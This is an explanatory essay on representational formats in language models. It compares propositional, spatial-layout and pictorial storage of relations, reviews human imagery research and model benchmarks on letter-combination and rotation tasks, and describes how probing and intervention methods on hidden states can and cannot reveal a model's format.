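# Propositions, spatial layouts or images: what probing shows about how language models represent relations

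## What does it mean to store a relation as a proposition, a spatial layout or an image?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. When someone describes a table to the model and then asks where the cup is, the model carries information from the description to the answer as numbers. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these models, including how those numbers are organised. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish a representation's *format*, the way it lays out information, from its *content*, what it is about. For example, a road map and a page of written directions may both describe the way from the station to the hotel, in which case they share much of their content but differ in format.

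Researchers mostly consider three formats for storing relations between things. A system with a *propositional format* stores relations as separate statements built from parts. A system with a *spatial layout* stores items as positions, so any process that compares positions can recover the relations. A system with a *pictorial format* stores an image-like array whose parts stand for parts of the visible scene. Psychologists began arguing in the 1970s about which of these formats the human mind uses, and much of the vocabulary now applied to language models comes from that argument.

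### A cup, a plate and a fork

Suppose that a cup stands to the left of a plate, and the plate to the left of a fork. As a list of statements, the scene takes two lines:

```
left-of(cup, plate)
left-of(plate, fork)
```

A spatial layout has a pair of coordinates for each item, here the distance along the table and the distance from its edge:

```
cup (1, 2)    plate (2, 2)    fork (3, 2)
```

A very coarse pixel array, with the table seen from above and a 1 for every dark cell, looks like this:

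```
0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 1
0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1
```

The list does not state that the cup is left of the fork. Deriving this takes a rule (if left-of(x, y) and left-of(y, z), then left-of(x, z)) and a process that finds the two statements that mention the plate and applies the rule to them. With the layout, it is enough to check that 1 is smaller than 3. Although nobody entered this relation separately, the positions determine it, along with the fact that the plate is between the other two. The advantage grows with the number of items. Ten objects in a row have 45 pairwise relations, and ten positions determine them all. A list that relates only neighbours has nine statements, and deriving the relation between the two ends takes eight applications of the rule.

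In *How Imagination Informs*, Myers makes the same point with a map of the United States on which people stick pins to mark where they live. When Evan adds a pin in Ohio, the map immediately shows that he lives north of Andrew in Texas, east of Chris in Nebraska, and closer to David in Pennsylvania than to Chris. Adding the sentence "Evan lives in Ohio" to a list of similar sentences doesn't show these relations. A reader would have to work them out from knowledge of where the states are. The difference comes from the rule of interpretation. On a map, a relation between marks (further up the sheet) represents a relation between places (further north), and any two marks are already related in some such way. Myers says photographs also work this way, so spatial layouts and images are alike in this respect.

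A list can hold as much information as a layout. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two senses in which representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if everything in either can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever follows quickly and easily from one follows quickly and easily from the other. The two statements about the cup, together with the rule, yield the same left-to-right order as the coordinates, but the amount of work differs. Much of that work is search. A program may have to go through a whole list to find the lines that fit together, whereas in a diagram the relevant items are often in one place. Larkin and Simon analysed representations on paper, but their observation that a representation's usefulness depends on the operations available for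 it applies to any system. A physics student who has never learnt to draw inferences from diagrams gets little out of one. Similarly, only a system that can compare positions can read the cup's relation to the fork directly from the coordinates.

The formats also differ in how much has to be updated when the scene changes. If someone moves the cup to the far right, the layout needs one new coordinate, but in a list that spells out every pair, each statement about the cup has to be replaced. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) discusses a case from animal research in which this difference bears on the choice between formats. Female baboons keep track of a hierarchy that ranks families and the females within each family, and they have to adjust promptly when a rank changes. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed in 2009 that they represent the hierarchy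 in something like a family tree. Moving one individual in a tree changes her relations to all the others at once, while sentence-like representations would need many separate updates.

One drawback of layouts is that they leave little room for vagueness. Suppose the description says only that the plate and the fork are both to the right of the cup. Two statements can record exactly that. A layout has to give the plate and the fork positions, so it fixes an order that the description left open, unless the system keeps a separate layout for each order. A layout also fixes distances. The coordinates above make the two gaps equal, though the original description didn't say they were.

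Johnson-Laird (1981), in *The Form and Function of Mental Models*, tried to use this weakness to show that people have both formats. He and Kannan Mani read out descriptions of five objects on a table. Half the descriptions fitted one layout and half fitted two. Participants judged whether a diagram matched each description and later took a surprise memory test, in which they ranked the original description, a reworded description of the same layout, and two descriptions with a different meaning. After one-layout descriptions, participants ranked both correct versions above the wrong ones on 88% of trials, against 58% after two-layout descriptions. But they remembered exact wording better after two-layout descriptions, ranking the original above the reworded version on 88% of trials, against 68% after one-layout ones. Johnson-Laird concluded that people build a layout when they can and lose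 the wording in the process, but remember the sentences when the layout is ambiguous.

Payne (1993), in *Memory for mental models of spatial descriptions*, tried to reproduce the memory result in three experiments with the same design but stricter rules for constructing the test descriptions, and found the reversal in none of them. He proposed that people remember the steps they took to build up the scene. He also pointed out that a single kind of representation could produce such a reversal if the original and reworded versions were closer together in memory for some descriptions than for others. These findings don't change the logical point that a layout cannot represent "the fork is next to the spoon" without placing the fork on a particular side.

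A picture has to specify much more. The grid above fixes the size of the plate, the shape of the cup and the angle of view, none of which appears in the statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* recounts Daniel Dennett's point that a picture of a tiger has a definite number of stripes, but people who imagine a tiger usually cannot say how many stripes it has. Critics answered that photographs are an extreme case and that a stick figure of a woman can leave it open whether she wears a watch. The number of stripes is harder to leave open, even in a stick figure of a tiger. The grid also lacks the names that the list includes, so some process has to recognise the block of four dark cells on the left as a cup before the grid can be used to answer a question about cups.

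### The argument about human imagery

When people visualise an apple, many report something like seeing one. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that the representation behind this experience works roughly like a picture. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that it works roughly like language, and that the impression of an inner picture is misleading. Neither denied that people have the experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a box that has a crude image of a rabbit on its surface. The image might come from a slide projector inside the box, or from a computer that turns pixels on and off according to a string of code, and you can't tell which by looking at the rabbit.

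Kosslyn's side therefore relied on measurements. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two objects at different angles and asked whether they were the same. The larger the angle between the objects, the longer people took, as if they were turning one of them in their heads. Kosslyn found that people took longer to move their attention between two points in an imagined picture when the points were further apart. Brain imaging also showed that visualising a triangle produces a roughly triangular pattern of activity in the primary visual cortex, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*. Pylyshyn offered other explanations for the response times and doubted that the arrangement of the visual cortex had anything to do with the format of images. The Stanford entry also reports a 2003 study in which researchers with vivid imagery tended to side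 with Kosslyn and those with faint imagery with Pylyshyn. By 2015 Kosslyn and others had declared the debate over.

Psychologists had meanwhile started to divide imagery into two kinds, which Hayashi and Hirata (2026) summarise in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*. Object imagery concerns how things look, including their colour, texture and shape, while spatial imagery concerns position, distance, movement and orientation. Kosslyn (2003) linked images of spatial relations to activity in the posterior parietal lobes, towards the back of the head. The split roughly matches the one between a pictorial format and a spatial layout, and a person or program could have one without the other. So although much of the evidence from rotation and scanning shows that people use a representation with spatial structure, it doesn't show that the representation includes colours or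 textures.

People with aphantasia, who report no mental imagery, reopened the question. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, put them at 1 to 4% of the population. They do almost as well as everyone else on imagery tasks, which they should fail if the tasks required mental pictures. Many say they use verbal strategies. Phillips (2026), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, lists four standard explanations: aphantasics describe ordinary imagery in unusual words, they misjudge their own experience, they have imagery that never becomes conscious, or they have none and solve the tasks some other way. He finds none of them satisfactory. Some researchers defend the idea of unconscious imagery, but Scholz (2025), in *Mental imagery through the lens of aphantasia*, argues that aphantasics do not have it. Bartolomeo (2026), in *Aphantasia and the mechanisms of visual mental imagery*, suggests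 that people born with the condition have visual representations but cannot properly access them. McCarty and Morales mention a further proposal, that aphantasics lack object imagery but keep spatial imagery. If so, some of these tasks can be solved with a spatial layout and don't require a picture.

McCarty and Morales drew the comparison with language models directly and gave several of them an imagery task of combining letters into shapes. They considered three explanations for success: propositional reasoning in a model trained only on text, propositional reasoning helped by earlier training on images, and pictorial imagery. They did not consider a spatial layout without a picture. Given the human debate, this looks like an omission, because the evidence on aphantasia makes that possibility the most interesting one.

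### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. That number picks out a vector, a long row of numbers, and the model then does arithmetic on these vectors. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023) stress in *A blind spot for large language models* that a person who types "cat" sees the shapes of three letters, while the model receives a token number. A model trained only on text therefore never takes in an image, even of the text itself. If it has a pictorial format, it must have built one from what people write about how things look.

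The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes how much information to take from that token and each earlier one, and the layer adds the resulting mixture to the token's vector. The layer's feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. In the sentence "The cup is left of the plate", a head can move information about the cup to the vector for "plate", but not information about the plate back to the vector for "cup", because "plate" comes later.

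A *hidden state* is the vector for one token at one layer. A typical model of about eight billion weights has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A seven-token sentence therefore has 224 hidden states, which contain a little over 900,000 numbers in total.

The *weights* are the numbers that training fixes, and the heads and feed-forward networks use them to transform the vectors. They stay the same for every prompt, whereas hidden states are computed for each prompt and differ between prompts. If someone has just typed that the cup is left of the plate, that fact is in the hidden states but not in the weights, and researchers call it an in-context fact. An example of an in-weights fact is that Paris is north of Marseille. A model can give the answer without finding it in the prompt, so training must have left it in the weights in some form. It appears in the hidden states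 only when a prompt requires it.

Most studies in this area record a model's hidden states and train a *probe*, a small separate model, to read some known quantity from them, such as the position of the cup. Few work on the weights directly, although people sometimes describe the research as probing a model's weights. Outsiders can study hidden states or weights only in open-weight models, such as those in the Qwen and DeepSeek families, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. With closed models such as Claude or Gemini, they can see little besides the output.

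### Why "it is all vectors" does not settle the question

A transformer stores everything as vectors, but knowing this isn't enough to identify the format. Computers store maps, photographs and novels alike as strings of 0s and 1s, yet maps and novels still represent information differently. Philosophers call the physical or numerical thing that carries content a *vehicle*, and vehicles of the same kind, such as vectors, can carry information in different formats.

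Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define the format of a representation as the set of constraints that determine which operations a system can perform on it. Some constraints limit the values each part can take, and others determine how changing one part limits the values of other parts. They compare this to action figures. On a good one each limb moves independently, but on a cheap one moving the left leg also moves the right. Two figures made of the same plastic can differ in how their limbs move, and two made of different materials can move the same way.

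Their example from neuroscience is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is at a particular spot. The spatial structure lies in the cells' activity, because cells for nearby spots tend to activate each other. The cells' positions in the brain don't match the layout of the spots, so looking at their arrangement wouldn't reveal a map.

A hidden state could store a relation in any of these three formats. In the simplest propositional format, one block of numbers would represent the relation, one the item on the left and one the item on the right. Overwriting the last block would change left-of(cup, plate) to left-of(cup, bowl) without affecting anything else. For a spatial layout, the model could use a fixed direction *u* in the space of vectors and place each object along it. The cup's position would be the dot product *u · h*(cup), where *h*(cup) is the hidden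 state for the cup, and later layers could check whether the cup is left of the fork by testing whether *u · h*(cup) is smaller than *u · h*(fork). Raising the cup's value far enough would change its relation to both the plate and the fork. For an image, 900 of the numbers could represent the cells of a 30-by-30 grid. They could appear in any order in the vector, as long as later layers treated the numbers for adjoining cells as neighbours.

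All three arrangements fit into the same 4,096 numbers. They differ in which changes occur together and in how later layers use the result, and researchers can investigate both.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think it is misleading to call the place-cell system a map, because the cells influence each other only with some probability and the system also seems to serve non-spatial tasks. They expect brains and artificial networks to contain formats that have no counterpart on paper. Statements, layouts and pictures are therefore best treated as three well-understood possibilities. A language model could combine them or use a format that nobody has named yet.

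*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a hidden state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable behaviour that holds up when circumstances vary a little, and the state must help cause that behaviour. For example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink the printer used. A traveller uses only the information about the streets to find the way, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets and not the ink. Similarly, a researcher may be able to calculate the cup's position very accurately from the hidden states even though the model never uses that information in its answer. Researchers can identify an *inert representation* of this kind only through an *intervention*,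 in which they deliberately change the hidden states to see whether the answer changes too.

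## Can a model's answers show which format it uses?

One way to test whether a model uses a particular format is to give it a task that seems to need that format and see whether it succeeds. This is easier than intervention and also works with closed models. Psychologists have long tested people this way. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales gave language models a task that many psychologists believed required mental pictures.

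### Turning a D into an umbrella

If you imagine a capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, so that the curve is on top, and put a J directly underneath, the result looks like an umbrella. Neither letter has anything to do with umbrellas, so it seems that people have to inspect the finished shape to find one. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, used instructions like these to reply to a 1985 experiment in which people who imagined an ambiguous figure, such as one that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, could not switch to its other interpretation. That result suggested that a mental image, unlike a picture, has a fixed interpretation. Finke and colleagues found that people can discover new interpretations of an imagined shape under suitable conditions. Slezak, in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, questioned their methods, so it was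 unclear what the task shows about people even before anyone gave it to a model.

McCarty and Morales reworked 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones. Each has two to four steps and is designed to keep the final shape unrecognisable until the last step. In one item, two lowercase o's sit side by side, a third rests on top of them in the middle, and a v touches the bottom. Reasonable answers include ice cream, balloons and a bouquet. Another item builds a computer mouse from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. The models read the instructions as text. The 100 human participants each listened to recordings of 15 items, because printed letters could have influenced the shapes they imagined, and they were not allowed to draw.

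Since an item can have several good answers, 376 other people graded the answers. They saw a drawing of the intended result and rated how well each answer described it, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "completely". The graders gave high marks to overly literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer and averaged their ratings with the graders'. Half of each score therefore comes from the researchers who designed the items and knew the intended answers.

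| | Mean score, words only | Mean score when generating images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.65 | |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.35 | |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| Human participants | 2.85 | |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 2.12 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 3 VL (open-weight, also trained on images) | 1.99 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 (open-weight) | 1.58 | |

The average human score is just below 3, the grade for an answer that fits the drawing "moderately". The best models scored higher than people, with p values below .0001. The p value for o3 was .0067, above the study's threshold of .0028 after correction for multiple comparisons, so by the study's own standard o3 did not reliably beat people. McCarty and Morales nevertheless include it among the models that did.

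Some models could also draw each step with an image generator, but this did not help. McCarty and Morales ran GPT-5, a reasoning model that writes intermediate text before it answers, at four reasoning settings from minimal to high. It did better when it wrote more. Memorised answers probably do not explain the scores, because most of the items were new and no model solved all 12 of the old ones.

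In a later conference poster, *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, McCarty and Morales (2026) looked at the mistakes. On a large proportion of the items, people and models went wrong in very different ways. The models' answers agreed with each other more than people's answers did, though graders often preferred the individual human answers. McCarty and Morales warn that similar scores may hide important differences in computation. The mistakes are good evidence that people and models process the instructions differently, but a difference in format is only one possible cause.

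### From text to a propositional format

McCarty and Morales became more cautious about what their results show. The 2025 version of their paper had the subtitle "Evidence for Propositional Reasoning-Based Mental Imagery in Large Language Models". They changed the title in the 2026 version, and in its abstract they call the ability a form of imagery that "may not be pictorial". However, they still describe it as propositional in the conclusion, and they use the phrase "(quasi-)propositional format" on the poster.

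Comparing the two Qwen models tests one of the paper's three explanations, propositional reasoning helped by earlier training on images. If such training helps, Qwen 3 VL should do better than Qwen 3. Its average was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .109), and both models scored too low for the comparison to show much. The three explanations do not include a spatial layout, but McCarty and Morales raise the idea in their discussion, suggesting that a model could extract the spatial relations between the parts of a shape while working only with text.

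This possibility is a serious problem for the propositional interpretation. The model's input and output are text, but its hidden states may use a different format. The human participants also heard their instructions and answered in words, but this doesn't show that they reasoned in words. The leading models in the study had learnt from images as well as text, so calling them text systems describes only what they received in this task.

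The benefit of longer reasoning is also compatible with more than one format. McCarty and Morales take it as a sign that language contributes to the solution. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so writing more tokens also lets it carry out more steps in sequence. A model that updated a spatial layout after every instruction would benefit from this too. It could even store the layout as positions in its written reasoning, for example by giving coordinates for the ends of each line.

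The study can support a narrower claim about the task. If the models have no pictorial format, then finding the umbrella doesn't require one. But it is hard to establish that they have none, because their answers don't rule out an image-like array in the hidden states.

One human participant came fifth out of 100 on the task despite having the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, which indicates aphantasia. Across the whole group, vividness did not predict performance (r = −.17, p = .09). Vivid images therefore don't seem to be necessary. McCarty and Morales take this as further support for a propositional format, but the participant could equally have used a spatial layout.

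### Anderson's argument

The psychologist John Anderson had already argued, in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), that no amount of evidence of this kind could identify a format. This is because experiments test a representation only together with the processes that create and use it, and a change in those processes can make up for a change in the representation.

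His proof divides thinking into three operations. *E* encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal representation, *T* transforms that representation, and *D* turns the result into a response. Suppose that the original system uses pictures and that a rule *f* translates every picture into a description. A rival system can then use descriptions throughout, with these operations:

```
E* = E, then f
T* = f⁻¹, then T, then f
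D* = f⁻¹, then D
```

Here f⁻¹ translates a description back into its picture. When the rival system runs its three operations in order, each *f* is followed by an f⁻¹ that undoes it. This leaves *E*, *T* and *D*, so the two systems give the same response to every stimulus. The rival also passes through a matching state at every stage, so its response times are the same too if its steps take as long as the original's.

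The proof requires the translation to preserve every distinction that the original representation makes, and to be reversible by a computable procedure. For a layout, a list of each object's coordinates meets this condition, but the two statements about the cup, the plate and the fork don't, because they contain no distances.

The rival system can work without turning each description back into a picture, although on paper it seems to need that roundabout step. Anderson showed this with an example from research on letter rotation. People see a tilted letter and have to decide whether it is normal or a mirror image, and they take longer the more it is tilted. A pictorial model stores the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, rotates it by small angles until it is upright and compares it with a stored grid. His propositional model lists the lines that make up the letter, their lengths, the angles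 between them and the tilt of the whole. It rotates the letter without a grid by changing only the tilt, a little at a time, so it also takes longer with larger tilts.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz objected that gradual rotation is unnatural for a propositional system, which could turn a letter upside down at once by swapping "left" with "right" and so on. Anderson replied that a computer can also rotate a grid by 180 degrees in a single step. Both the propositional model and the grid model need an extra assumption to explain why people rotate things slowly.

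The argument applies directly to language models. A model encodes the prompt, transforms the resulting vectors and turns them into an answer, but anyone without access to those vectors sees only the prompt and the answer. Gemini 3 Pro could have scored 3.65 using statements, a layout or an image, given suitable processes to operate on them.

### What can narrow the choice

Anderson thought some theories of thinking were better than others. Many combinations of representation and process make false predictions, and he thought that finding one that fits all the known results would be a considerable achievement. He also suggested looking at physical evidence, simplicity and efficiency. The programming language INTERLISP, in use at the time, shows how efficiency might help. Its predecessor stored everything in lists, but programmers added arrays for grid-like information and strings for text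 because lists made some operations very slow. By analogy, Anderson found it plausible that people have separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information. However, he thought efficiency could at most show that there are several formats, not what they are.

His critics thought that behaviour could reveal more. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that the theorem supported Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of competing theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. He also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credit just because it can account for data that supported an image model. This seems right as a point about how to weigh theories, because predicting a pattern in advance exposes a theory to failure in a way that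 adjusting it afterwards does not. But a successful prediction helps identify the format only if it comes from the format, and in the rotation experiments it came mostly from assumptions about the process.

Response times can sometimes distinguish between procedures that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, calls such procedures weakly equivalent, and strongly equivalent if they also pass through matching sequences of intermediate states. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw up to six digits and then had to say whether a further digit had been among them. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that they went through the whole list even after finding a match, although stopping early would have been more efficient. Buller concludes that theorists shouldn't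 choose a model of the mind merely because it is the most elegant or efficient, which weakens one of Anderson's criteria. Anderson's rival system is harder to exclude by timing because it is strongly equivalent to the original.

Buller also argues that timing can decide between computational theories only if the states they propose correspond to particular types of brain state. Psychologists would then have to study the brain anyway. But recordings of brain activity, like timing data, mix representations with processes, and some of the activity may be a by-product, as Hauk and Tschentscher (2013) explain in *The Body of Evidence*. Pavlov's dog salivates when it hears the bell, but salivating doesn't help it to recognise the sound. The remedy is to alter the activity in a brain region, for instance with magnetic pulses, and measure whether performance changes.

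Timing is even less useful for language models. A standard transformer puts every token through the same layers, so a larger rotation doesn't make it spend longer on a token. The closest equivalent to response time is the amount of reasoning text, but that also depends on how the developers trained the model to write. Physical evidence is much better than in neuroscience, because researchers can record every hidden state of an open-weight model exactly and change any number they choose.

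### Rotation with an external tool

Models do much worse on other tasks that psychologists associate with imagery. Hayashi and Hirata gave models 40 problems, each showing a stack of cubes next to three alternatives, and asked which alternative wasn't a rotated version of the first stack. People get about 79% right, and guessing would give 33%. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, got 50%, and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-30B got 20%.

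GPT-5.2 then got a tool that stored each object in three dimensions, rotated it on command and sent back a picture of the new view. The model no longer had to rotate objects internally and could keep turning one until it matched or clearly did not. Over ten runs it scored between 50% and 62.5%, solving at best five more problems than without the tool. It could compare pictures well enough once they were lined up. When the tool offered a command that reset all objects to the same standard view, so that matching stacks looked identical, accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%.

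A simpler test helps to explain the failure. Hayashi and Hirata showed GPT-5.2 two views of an object that differed by a 15-degree rotation and asked which way it had turned. The model got one of the six directions right. When the object had turned down, it answered "up", on the grounds that the top was visible. VGGT, a transformer that other researchers trained to recover camera positions, found the rotation between two larger views in 41 of 80 cases. GPT-5.2 with the tool aligned 14 of the same 80 pairs. Transformers can evidently learn to do this, so the architecture isn't the main obstacle.

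Hayashi and Hirata conclude that current models lack spatial imagery and rely on propositional reasoning instead. GPT-5.2 kept describing the stacks in words, as a flat plate of four cubes with one attached below, even after being told to match the views by eye. But a model that explains itself in text will give a verbal explanation whatever format it uses. The tool also stored and turned the object for the model, so the experiment mainly tested whether the model could interpret the pictures it got back. A model with an excellent spatial layout would also fail if it misread the views.

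The results count against the idea that success on the umbrella task shows a general ability to imagine things. People seem to use the same ability to combine letters and to rotate cubes, but models from the GPT-5 family do better than people at combining letters and far worse at rotating cubes. Letters may be a special case, because people often write about their shapes and the things they resemble.

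### The models that outsiders can examine

Models also struggle with rotation when everything is in words, so misread pictures can't fully explain the problem. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures with detailed descriptions that include distances and angles, and wrote nearly 3,900 questions about them. On the rotation questions, people scored 68%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 45%, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 37%, where guessing would give 25%. Reasoning barely helped DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 36% without it. On questions about how a scene looks from someone else's position, reasoning raised its score from 33% to 47%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73% on those questions, slightly above the human score of 71%.

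The models that beat people are all closed, so outside researchers can't examine their hidden states to find out how they do it. McCarty and Morales tested four open-weight models on the umbrella task (Qwen 3, Qwen 3 VL, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b), and none reached the human average. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is newer than DeepSeek R1, scored only 12 points above chance on rotation. Researchers can examine Qwen 3's hidden states as it fails the umbrella task, but those wouldn't show which format Gemini 3 Pro uses when it succeeds. To study a format that works, outside researchers need simpler tasks that open-weight models can already do.

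## What would count as evidence of a format inside a model?

Suppose an open-weight model, given a description of objects in a row, reliably identifies which of two is further left. The information behind its answers is often fairly easy to find in the hidden states. The format of that information is much harder to establish, because the most common tool, the linear probe, can give the same result for a list of statements as for a spatial layout.

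### Reading a position from hidden states

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on many descriptions and saves the hidden state for "cup" at one layer. If *h* is this vector, the probe estimates the cup's position as

```
estimate = w · h + b
```

Here *w* is a vector with one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The researcher chooses both to minimize the squared errors on the training descriptions. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, there are 4,097 values to adjust, so a probe trained on 1,000 descriptions can usually match any set of positions, even random ones. So only its performance on held-out descriptions, which were not used in training, counts.

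The usual score is R squared, which compares the probe's errors with the errors from always guessing the average. Suppose the cup stands at 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four held-out descriptions, and the probe estimates 0.2, 0.9, 2.1 and 2.8. Its squared errors add up to 0.10. Guessing 1.5 every time would give 5, so R squared is 1 − 0.10/5, or 0.98. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average.

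A good score may still reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers. They also trained probes to predict random tags. Each word kept the same tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the added flexibility helped almost entirely with memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. When selectivity is low, a high score on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

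Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

For positions, the equivalent is to shuffle the correct answers among the descriptions. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geography in language models, does this ten times and reports how much smaller the probe's error is on the real answers. But random labels don't exclude every shortcut. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, although the other results suggested the opposite. Hidden states encode which word they belong to,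 so a tag that depends only on the word isn't really absent from them.

A control therefore has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the worry was that probes might detect only a hidden state's position in the written reasoning. One of its controls gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position.

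Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, used a different set of rules as a control instead of random labels. They trained a transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid. They then used one probe to read the state of the grid partway through a program, and another to read the state that would result if the commands meant something else. If the alternative rules are at least as easy to learn, but the probe does better with the real ones, the model must have contributed to the difference.

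Principal component analysis uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the objects line up from left to right along the first component, the researcher cannot have trained that order into the result. However, the largest variation may have nothing to do with the task, and the model may rely on a direction along which the states vary very little.

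### The same order as a list and as a layout

A small example shows why these tools cannot identify the format. From left to right, a row contains a plate, a glass, a cup and a fork. A system could store this order as six yes-or-no statements, one for each pair:

```
cup left of plate?     0
cup left of fork?      1
cup left of glass?     0
plate left of fork?    1
plate left of glass?   1
fork left of glass?    0
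```

An object's rank is the number of objects to its left. For the cup, that is 3 minus its three entries, or 3 − 0 − 1 − 0 = 2. For the glass, which comes second in each of its statements, the rank is the sum of its entries, or 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Both are weighted sums plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes. With the right weights, the probe recovers every object's position in all 24 orders, with an R squared of 1, although the list contains no positions.

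The usual checks don't help. The probe has only seven adjustable values, so it cannot fit random positions for 24 orders, and this makes it look highly selective. Principal component analysis doesn't help either, because three directions account for 83% of the variation in the six entries across the 24 orders, and a probe reads the ranks from those same directions.

A probe can recover the statements from the positions just as easily. If a system stores the positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the probe can subtract the cup's position from the fork's and check whether the result is positive. Doing this for each pair gives all six statements without error. Being able to read out statements or positions therefore doesn't show which format the system uses, even with complete access to the stored numbers. Anderson's argument about behaviour relied on a similar translation between formats.

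If the description gives unequal distances and a probe recovers them, the model must have stored more than these six statements, though it could have stored a list of distances. If the list contains only the three statements about neighbours, no linear probe can tell whether the cup is second or third for every arrangement of the other objects, because in both cases the cup has one neighbour on each side and the remaining statement is about two other objects. If a linear probe does succeed after the model has read only about neighbours, the model has probably worked out further relations, either as positions or as a longer list.

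### Changing the hidden states

Probes only read, so researchers also intervene on a hidden state and let the remaining layers continue from there. The common methods are:

```
steering:   new h = h + a v
patching:   new h = the hidden state from another prompt
erasing:    new h = h − (u · h) u
```

Steering adds a vector *v*, scaled by *a*, to the model's activations. If adding a vector along the probe's direction makes the model answer as though a cup were further right, that direction affects the answer. A large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the vector's effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

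In patching, a researcher runs the model on two descriptions that differ only in where the cup is, then copies the hidden state at one token and layer from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to match the second description, information about the cup's location passes through that token at that layer. But copying the whole vector replaces everything in it, so the result shows where the information is, not what format it has. Copying only part of the vector can reveal more about the format.

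Erasing removes the hidden state's component along a direction *u* of length 1. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues found such a direction with a probe, removed it and measured the change in performance. If performance falls much more than when they remove a random direction, the model's performance probably depended on information along that direction. If it doesn't fall, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy.

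A method that reads a relation from a model accurately may still rarely change the model's predictions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as Tokyo being part of Japan in four open-weight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, their linear method identified the correct larger category for 75% of test items. Steering along the directions they had found made a chosen wrong category more probable than the original one 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions. For organisms in the larger Qwen3 14B, however, the method identified the correct category 80% of the time but changed the prediction only 12% of the time.

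Models sometimes fail to use information that is present in them. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of cases where the model had answered incorrectly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Only about 12% of the features the probe relied on most were also among those that most affected the model's output. Removing these shared features reversed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

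Choosing between formats takes predictions about how the information behaves, and the definitions of a list and a layout supply four.

### Four tests that follow from the definitions

If a model stores a layout, relations the description left unstated should be available without extra steps. Suppose the model has read only that the plate is left of the glass, the glass is left of the cup, and the cup is left of the fork. If it stores these statements as a list, it must apply the rule for combining statements twice to relate the plate to the fork. A model that is prevented from writing out its reasoning can only take these steps in its layers. Researchers can therefore check whether answers about distant objects emerge in later layers than answers about neighbours.

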